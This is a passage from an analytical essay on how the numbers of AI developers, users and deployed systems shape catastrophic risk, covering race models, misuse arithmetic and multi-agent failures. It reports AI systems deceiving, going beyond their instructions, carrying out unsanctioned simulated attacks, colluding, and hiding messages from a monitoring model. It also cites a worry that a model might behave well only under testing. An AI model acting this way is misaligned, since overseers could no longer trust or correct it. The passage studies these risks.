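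A group of developers can make the same mistake even if all of them are responsible. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each person can do something that affects everyone and wants only what is best for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits spread across the country and destroyed large areas of farmland.

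Suppose N people each estimate the true value V* of an action, with independent random errors, and each person acts if their own estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. If the action is harmful, the probability that at least one person acts is 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose that deploying a certain AI system has a true value of −1, and that each developer's estimate of that value has a standard error of 1. A developer will deploy the system only if its estimate is too high by more than one standard error, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one deploys the system is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The estimates are right on average, and their average becomes more reliable as the number of developers grows. But whether the system is deployed depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be further above the true value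 with ten developers than with two.

Profit makes this worse. If each developer also expects a private gain worth 0.5 on the same scale, the chance that any given developer deploys the harmful system rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of ten does rises from 82% to over 97%.

The model assumes that the value of an action does not depend on who takes it. This is roughly true of publishing a dangerous discovery, but less true of launching a product, because a careful company can monitor its customers and withdraw the product if something goes wrong. The model also assumes that developers err independently. If ten developers all relied on the same evaluation, they would make the same mistake or none, and the risk would fall from 82% back to 16%. According to Carlsmith, however, shared errors could also make matters worse, because a system whose goals require it to be deployed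 has a reason to behave well in tests and might mislead all its testers in the same direction.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more cautious than their own estimates suggest. Someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has, and consider that their own estimate may be the highest. In an example where good and bad actions are equally common, the best policy is for each person to act only if their own estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, and above 1 when there are four. With four developers, the higher threshold reduces the chance that someone deploys a system with a true value of −1 from about 50% to 9%, while a system with a true value of +1 still has a 94% chance of deployment.

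This remedy works only if developers know roughly how many others face the same choice and expect them to be equally cautious. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest a blunter remedy, in which each person keeps their own opinion but leaves the decision to the group or to somebody it has chosen. Even letting the tallest person decide would hold the risk at 16% for any number of people. They prefer deferring to existing laws and institutions, which people are more likely to accept. Either way, the benefit depends on every capable developer obeying, and a developer in another country may not recognise the institution.

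The same arithmetic applies in reverse to anything that needs everyone's consent, such as a coordinated halt. If a halt has a true value of +1 and each of ten developers judges it with the same standard error, there is an 82% chance that at least one will refuse. Adding developers therefore makes a harmful deployment more likely and a useful agreement less likely, even if all of them mean well.

### Racing to be first

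In models of AI races, unlike in the arguments so far, newcomers can change how existing developers behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

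Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, so a team gains little by cutting safety, but when µ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by taking more risk.

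In the simplest version, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival that would otherwise have won is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal, so

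s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1 and e = 1, this is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win by being careful, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are more careful. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, but it cuts safety to stay ahead when the runner-up is close. Its safety level is the capability gap between the two divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

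| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but there are two exceptions. When teams know nothing about capabilities and µ is at least en, they all choose complete safety, and adding another team changes this only if it raises en above µ. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

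Today's developers know a good deal about each other's capability, because companies publish test scores and independent testers rank their models within days of release. But companies also have models they haven't released, so the situation only partly resembles the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability and more teams always mean more risk. The size of µ is harder to judge, because nobody has measured how much speed a frontier developer gains by cutting safety.

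The model also implies that development is safest when teams can't see each other's capabilities, which may not hold when rivals interact for years. According to the economist Li Gan, a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) has the opposite result, with hidden capabilities making it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. In a single race, a team that can't see its rivals can't react to a close competitor. But two firms that have agreed to slow down each need to see that the other is complying.

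In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which only the winner builds an AI, so extra teams add danger only by lowering safety levels. If several teams finish, each also adds its own chance of disaster. The paper suggests that merging teams would usually help, as would building trust between them. Merging them all into a single worldwide project, however, would have its own dangers.

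### How fast competitors would go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the current race in more detail. In the model, laboratories divide their compute among serving customers, making models more capable and researching safety. The danger grows with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. In the main scenario, slower development reduces the total danger because researchers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability.

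The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%.

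Competing laboratories go faster than they would if they set their pace together, for two reasons. A catastrophe would hurt all of them, but each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Going faster also improves each laboratory's chance of arriving first and winning a commercial prize. Having more laboratories strengthens the first effect, because each of three laboratories counts a third of the danger it adds, but each of ten counts only a tenth. Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, even if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. In a variant where every new laboratory brings its own danger, each may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

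These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that competing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to make that choice rational, which requires a very strong contest. At that pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative danger by 8.3 percentage points, yet a laboratory that ignored the prize would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.75 points. The model is therefore better evidence about what follows if laboratories race this hard than about whether they do. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes it rational to put half of compute into capability research.

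One of Gan's results complicates the case against spreading AI knowledge. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, the race would slow to the coordinated pace. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each laboratory would also bear all the danger it added, because its research would advance everyone's systems. Unlike this ideal, real open releases come late, companies keep part of their research private, and foreign rivals can use the published part without publishing anything in return. The effect of openness on the race therefore depends on what developers share and how quickly. Publishing the weights of a trailing model, for example, does little to reduce the prize for being first.

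### Sharing technology to keep a rival out

A leader might also share technology to persuade a rival to stop competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, explores this idea. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

The model has two states, one of which is ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race, benefits the winner greatly and harms the loser greatly. The leader can give the laggard any discovery the laggard lacks.

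In the cooperative outcome, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader is experimenting and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

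Paying a rival to stay out of the race would not work as well as sharing technology with it. The leader would eventually be so far ahead that it no longer had a reason to pay. The rival would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

Whether the deal is possible depends mainly on how much each discovery is worth before anyone reaches transformative AI. If these ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will either accept the deal or give up without one. If they are worth more, the laggard will keep researching however far behind it is, and the leader must then consider the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When the laggard is three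 or more behind, the leader refuses to share because it expects to win anyway. Both accept the deal only when the gap is two. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the two will not agree at any gap.

Ordinary AI discoveries already seem to be worth a lot. Moonshot's revenue, for example, grew quickly while its models trailed the best American ones. A laggard is therefore unlikely to drop out on its own, and a deal may be possible only within a narrow range of gaps, or not at all. It is unclear whether a lag of four to eight months falls within that range, because the model measures gaps in discoveries rather than months. The leader also has less to offer if the laggard can already get much of the technology from published weights and distillation without promising anything in return.

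The model is also hard to apply to a field with many developers. It covers only two states, and a leader that struck a bargain with one laggard would still have to deal with the rest. The bargain reduces the number of actors working at the frontier, but it spreads slightly older technology, some of which may be useful for weapons.

### How developers respond to their rivals

Carlsmith warns that abstract models are a poor guide to "the concrete mess of social and political reality", so observing how people and companies behave is also useful. He notes that drug companies also gain from being first, but this has not led to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and customers' expectations keep standards high enough.

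*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on their position and on what their opponents had done, and early aggressive moves tended to produce more unsafe choices later. A high personal risk did not stop them from choosing unsafe development. This supports the main assumption of the race models, that people take risks in response to rivals and not only because they underestimate the danger. But the participants, unlike people running companies, did not have regulators, employees or a reputation to consider.

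OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best recent test of whether a leading company will slow down while its rivals do not. It paused the training of its models in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. It paused again in late September, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Hours before the second pause, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, the agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

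On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*).

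The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI competitively. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, as Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. A company that cared only about staying ahead would probably have released the model, so the case is evidence against the crudest version of the racing argument.

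OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weaker evidence that competition has little effect on caution. OpenAI was under pressure from lawmakers and experts after a series of public incidents, so releasing the model could have hurt the company too. The model's faults would also have bothered customers, since a business has little use for an agent that deceives it. Carlsmith worries more about a system that seems useful and well behaved in tests, because a developer has much less reason to hold it back. OpenAI also said it would build later versions on the same base model, so it gave up a launch but kept the underlying system. Its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on the market even though UK AISI found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

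In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Jackson expects companies that trail OpenAI and Anthropic to have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models. This is a prediction, but it agrees with the experiment's finding that people who fall behind take more risks. It suggests that OpenAI's restraint is a poor guide to what a tenth or twentieth developer would do, because a leader can delay more easily than a company that still has to win customers.

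The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, as one would expect from companies that prefer a slower race but do not want to slow down alone. On 29 September six AI and chip companies, including both of them, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The audits may make each system safer, but signatories still have as much to gain from going faster.

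By imposing a common limit, a government can sometimes stop a race to the bottom among companies at home, but stopping one between countries is much harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival state. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but afterwards told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon reported that Trump gave the country's lead over China as the reason.

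## Wider access and deliberate misuse

For deliberate misuse, the number of people who can use a capable model matters most. A terrorist or an extortionist only needs a model that is good enough for the attack, and it makes no difference to them how many companies could have trained it. Someone who downloads a model several months behind the frontier may use it to hurt people, even though they haven't joined the race between developers.

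The number of developers still matters somewhat, because people who want help with an attack will look for the system least likely to refuse. Kyle Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts. Another company with strict safeguards therefore adds little danger, but a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model gives everyone access at once.

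### Counting attackers

The expected number of successful attacks is

people with access × share willing to attack × chance of success with AI help.

Suppose one person in a million would try to kill many strangers. If a developer gives a model only to 1,000 vetted organisations, and each counts as one user, the expected number of willing attackers is 0.001. If 100 million people download the model, the expected number is 100.

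These invented figures understate the risk of restricted access because they count each organisation as one person. If each of the 1,000 organisations let 1,000 employees use the model, there would be a million users and one expected attacker. But vetting should lower the share of users willing to misuse the model, and employers can keep records of what their staff do. The share also depends on the crime, since far more people are willing to commit fraud than mass murder.

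Most willing attackers exist whether or not they have AI, and a few would succeed without it. Wider access is responsible only for the difference. If N is the number of people with access, w is the share willing to attack, and the chance of success is s₀ without AI and s₁ with it, access adds

N × w × (s₁ − s₀)

successful attacks. This assumes that w stays the same, but some people who would never have tried a difficult attack may try an easy one.

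### Materials, skill and detection

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances that an attacker gets the materials, has the skill to use them, and avoids detection until it is too late to stop the attack. Suppose that, without AI, 10% of willing attackers can get the materials, 1% of those have the skill, and 20% of those escape detection. The chance of success is then 0.02%, so 100 willing attackers would carry out 0.02 successful attacks on average. If AI raises the share with enough skill from 1% to 5%, the expected number rises fivefold to 0.1, but the other two barriers still keep it low.

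AI helps least with obtaining materials. Someone can use a model to find out what to buy, but they still need a supplier who will sell it to them. This barrier hardly exists for a cyberattack, which needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

AI could help attackers most by making up for skills they lack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a willingness to kill. When it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, nobody died, because the cult had grown a strain used in vaccines. A competent adviser might have caught the mistake, but few experts would have advised a cult on this.

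Wider access also makes misuse harder to detect. A company can report suspicious requests to a model it hosts, but The Strategist, an Australian policy site, describes uncensored models as nearly impossible to monitor once people run them on their own machines. An AI adviser can also replace human accomplices, who might talk to the police. Investigators then have to rely on offline activity, such as purchases and travel. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes other weapons easier to control.

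Deterrence aims to reduce the share of people who are willing to attack. The threat of prison may discourage a ransomware gang, whose members want to stay free and spend their money. It has much less effect on people who expect or hope to die in the attack. It is also weaker when investigators can't tell who was responsible, as is common with cyberattacks. But even someone who is ready to die usually wants the attack to work, so good defences may discourage people whom the threat of punishment does not. That threat can also deter others from helping them or selling them materials.

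### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that humanity has avoided black balls mainly by luck, and that it can't uninvent a technology.

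Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to make, but nobody knew this before physicists had done the research. He imagines that people could have released the atom's energy with sand, glass, metal and a microwave oven. Governments could not have kept such common materials from everyone, and a tiny number of people could have destroyed many cities.

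The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

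- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or to protect interests that all countries share.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, everyone has access to a nuclear weapon and an attempt to use one is almost certain to succeed, so even a tiny share of willing people would be disastrous. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If education and better mental health care reduced that number by 90%, 800 would remain. Bostrom therefore doesn't expect much from changing people's motives alone, and concentrates on preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones,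 and computers and human monitors watch for forbidden activity.

Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. One objection is that the evidence for it is mostly thought experiments. No invention has yet allowed a lone person to destroy a city, and there may be no easy way to do it. But the historical record is only mildly reassuring, because it covers technologies that required large organisations or rare skills to use, and that would change if AI supplied the skills.

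Another objection is that inventions affect each other, unlike balls in an urn. A new virus is much less dangerous to a society that can produce a vaccine in weeks, so whether a technology is a black ball depends on what else people have invented by then. Bostrom accepts this and recommends developing protective technologies first. The disagreement is then about timing, so it matters how long a dangerous capability stays with a few developers before it spreads.

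The most serious objection is that the remedy, a government able to watch everyone, could also suppress all opposition, perhaps permanently. This lock-in may be as bad as the disaster that surveillance was meant to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny. The objection does not make the hypothesis less likely, but it means that people should want strong evidence of a black ball before they accept the remedy. It also gives them a reason to prefer narrower measures, such as controls on a few dangerous materials.

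### Offence and defence

Whether wider access leads to more harm also depends on how much the same technology helps defenders. One measure of the balance between offence and defence is how much defenders must spend to cancel out each dollar an attacker spends. If they need less than a dollar, the technology favours defence and its spread may make people safer.

For example, American and British agencies tried for years to keep strong encryption to themselves, but failed as academics published encryption methods and personal computers became powerful enough to run them. Criminals gained private communications, but so did everyone else, and online banking now depends on encryption. If code-breaking had become easy sooner than code-making, the same spread of knowledge and computing power would have exposed bank accounts and state secrets to anyone with a computer.

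Cyberattack may come to resemble encryption, with wide access helping defenders more than attackers. A program's owner can use the same models as an attacker to find flaws, then repair them and send the repairs to millions of machines at almost no cost. Software companies can also use the newest models before criminals get something comparable. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Many organisations install repairs late, and some hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody repairs any more. AI may therefore favour defenders where software is well maintained and attackers everywhere else, at least for several years.

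Biology looks worse for defenders than software does, because human bodies can't be patched remotely. Defenders have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then give it to people one at a time, and AI speeds up only some of that work. A contagious disease also spreads by itself, so a single successful attack could kill people all over the world. Biological attackers do face physical obstacles that hackers do not, and they may be unable to protect their own side. Successful cyberattacks are therefore likely to be frequent but mostly limited in their damage, while successful biological attacks are likely to be rare but could be far worse. The calculation needs a factor for the harm each attack does, as well as the number of attacks.

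### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured how AI affects laboratory skill. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

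Few people in either group completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even this fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

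The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the poor result can't be due to those filters.

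The trial is weak evidence that AI has no effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4. In the invented example above, a 1.3-fold increase would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.02 to 0.026, and a 2.4-fold increase would raise it to about 0.05.

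The trial measured little besides skill. The laboratory supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did not have to avoid detection or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial also tested novices, and people with biology degrees may be better at judging a model's advice. Above all, the models date from mid-2025, and a trial of late-2026 models could produce very different results. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

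### What AI did alone in a simulated network

The evidence on hacking is more recent and more alarming. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run.

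Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only a goal, the models worked out their own experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

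Automated security software was running, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. The test therefore shows that the models had enough skill, but not that they could have escaped detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Zorz adds that the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

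UK AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same performance. This difference matters less for proliferation, because people can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, people will be able to download one comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-2027.

Real products have been harder to break than Zero Energy. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on actual software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. Well-protected systems may therefore resist attack for some time, but the rate of improvement suggests that their owners should not count on it.

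The two kinds of evidence are consistent with the difference between biology and hacking. A would-be biological attacker still has to do delicate work by hand, which the novices struggled with even when they had AI and a laboratory, whereas a hacker can have the model do the whole job. For attacks that a model can carry out by itself, the number of people with access may soon matter more than how many of them have any skill.

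### Recorded misuse

Few attacks using open-weight models have been publicly recorded. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that queried one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate commands for infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. Such a group could have written the commands itself, so the case shows that attackers will use open models but not that the model gave them a new ability.

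A developer can do little to enforce its terms of use on people who already have a model's weights. Meta forbade military use of its Llama model, but in 2024 researchers with ties to the Chinese army used it to build a tool called ChatBIT, according to a Reuters report described in AIM Research's *Open Source AI Is Giving Rise To National Security Nightmares*. They intended the tool for gathering intelligence and making operational decisions. There is no sign that anyone used it in an attack.

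Misuse is much more common where AI removes nearly every obstacle. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were using freely available image generators to make sexual images of children. The offenders needed no special materials and little skill, and they could work in private.

Terrorists also use AI, though it is often unclear which models. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. She also describes an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office, published in November 2026, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. All four are hosted services, which complicates the case against open weights, because publishing a model adds less danger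 if people can already get similar help from a closed one.

The small number of known cases may mean that open models have not helped attackers much, or that nobody finds out when they do, since developers have no record of how downloaded models are used.

### Assessments from 2026

Experts disagree about how much will change. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that 272 experts gave in late 2025 and could revise after reading each other's reasons. On average, they thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would lead to a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe. A cyberattack could therefore qualify without killing anyone, so the figure is not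 an estimate of the risk of mass death. It is also an average of opinions about events with almost no track record.

Specialists in terrorism are often more cautious. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Broekaret and Clarke, who study jihadist groups, think tools that make planning easier will be especially useful to decentralised organisations and lone attackers, but they doubt that predictions of pandemonium will prove correct. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The misuse calculation partly supports this, since bombings and shootings require less skill, so more of the people willing to attack could carry them out.

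*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, assumes that a major attack will happen and works backwards. Stephen Casper, Juelich and two colleagues examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. They include two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. Investigators could test these predictions against a real attack, which they couldn't do with a general warning that AI will help terrorists. But the predictions describe the likely form of an attack more than its probability, and a plausible scenario can make an event seem more likely than it is.

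The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) approaches the same problem as one of arms control. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025) announced a project to map the ways malicious actors could get AI capabilities and then examine whether existing nonproliferation and arms control systems could help. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) described a growing risk from the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors and argued that policy had not kept pace. Arms control can reach these actors only indirectly, if governments agree to control what companies release or what suppliers sell.

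## The number of systems in operation

More chips allow more AI systems to run, even if the numbers of developers and users stay the same. The added risk depends on whether the extra systems are copies of one model or different models.

### Copies and distinct models

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they also have the same flaws. Suppose a model badly mishandles a kind of request that comes up once in a million tasks. A single copy doing 1,000 tasks a day will get such a request about once every three years, but 1,000 copies will get one about once a day. With more copies, the same flaw does more damage sooner. People may also be more likely to notice it, which is useful if the early failures are small.

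Each additional model brings its own flaws but may not share those of the others. Suppose one deployment runs 1,000 copies of a single model, and another runs 100 copies of each of ten models. Suppose also that each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that makes all its copies fail, and that the ten models' flaws are independent.

| | One model, 1,000 copies | Ten models, 100 copies each |
|---|---|---|
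| Average number of copies that fail | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that any copies fail | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that at least 500 fail | 5% | 0.006% |

Ten models are more likely than one to include a model that fails, just as ten developers are more likely than one to have an accident. If 100 failing copies are enough to cause a catastrophe, the single model is safer. If it takes 500, because the working systems can contain a smaller failure, ten models are far safer. If the harm is proportional to the number of failing copies, the two arrangements are equally bad on average.

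Real models do not fail independently, for the same reasons that developers do not. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) add in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that leading models share much of their training data, and they expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents. If one percentage point of each model's 5% risk came from a flaw common to all ten, the chance that all 1,000 copies fail would rise from practically zero to about 1%. The number of AI products is therefore a poor measure of diversity, because ten companies that adapt the same open-weight model may sell ten products that fail in the same way.

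### When different systems interact

AI systems that work well alone can still cause harm together. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete or check each other.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The failure rate is unsurprising, since the researchers chose incompatible rules. But each model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either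 one alone would not have revealed the problem.

In a cascade, one system's error passes to others and grows. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, such as a humorous one or one for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered factual questions about the original article using only the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Human editors might lose facts too, but AI systems can pass text along much faster, with nobody reading it in between.

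An attack can spread the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2024) on networks of up to a million agents, in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through the agents' routine exchanges. The number of steps to reach every agent grew with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a thousand takes about ten steps and reaching a million takes about twenty. A mixture of different models would probably slow such an attack, because an image that works on one model may not work on another.

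Experiments on conflict have been discouraging. Piatti and colleagues (2024) gave 15 language models shared resources to manage, such as a fishing lake. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight simulated countries, and all five models they tested escalated conflicts in some form, even from a neutral start. Today's models are much more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing the goals that set them against each other or against people.

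The best real-world evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. This strongly suggests that fairly simple programs learned to keep prices high.

Language models can also hide messages from a system monitoring them. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked one model to conceal a message in innocent-looking text, so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. Success rates rose when the two models had background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The models were following instructions and usually failed, but the result matters because many safety plans rely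 on one AI system to check another. It also makes choosing an overseer difficult, since a copy of the same model may have the same blind spots, while a different model may miss a signal that the copies understand.

### Flaws in published weights

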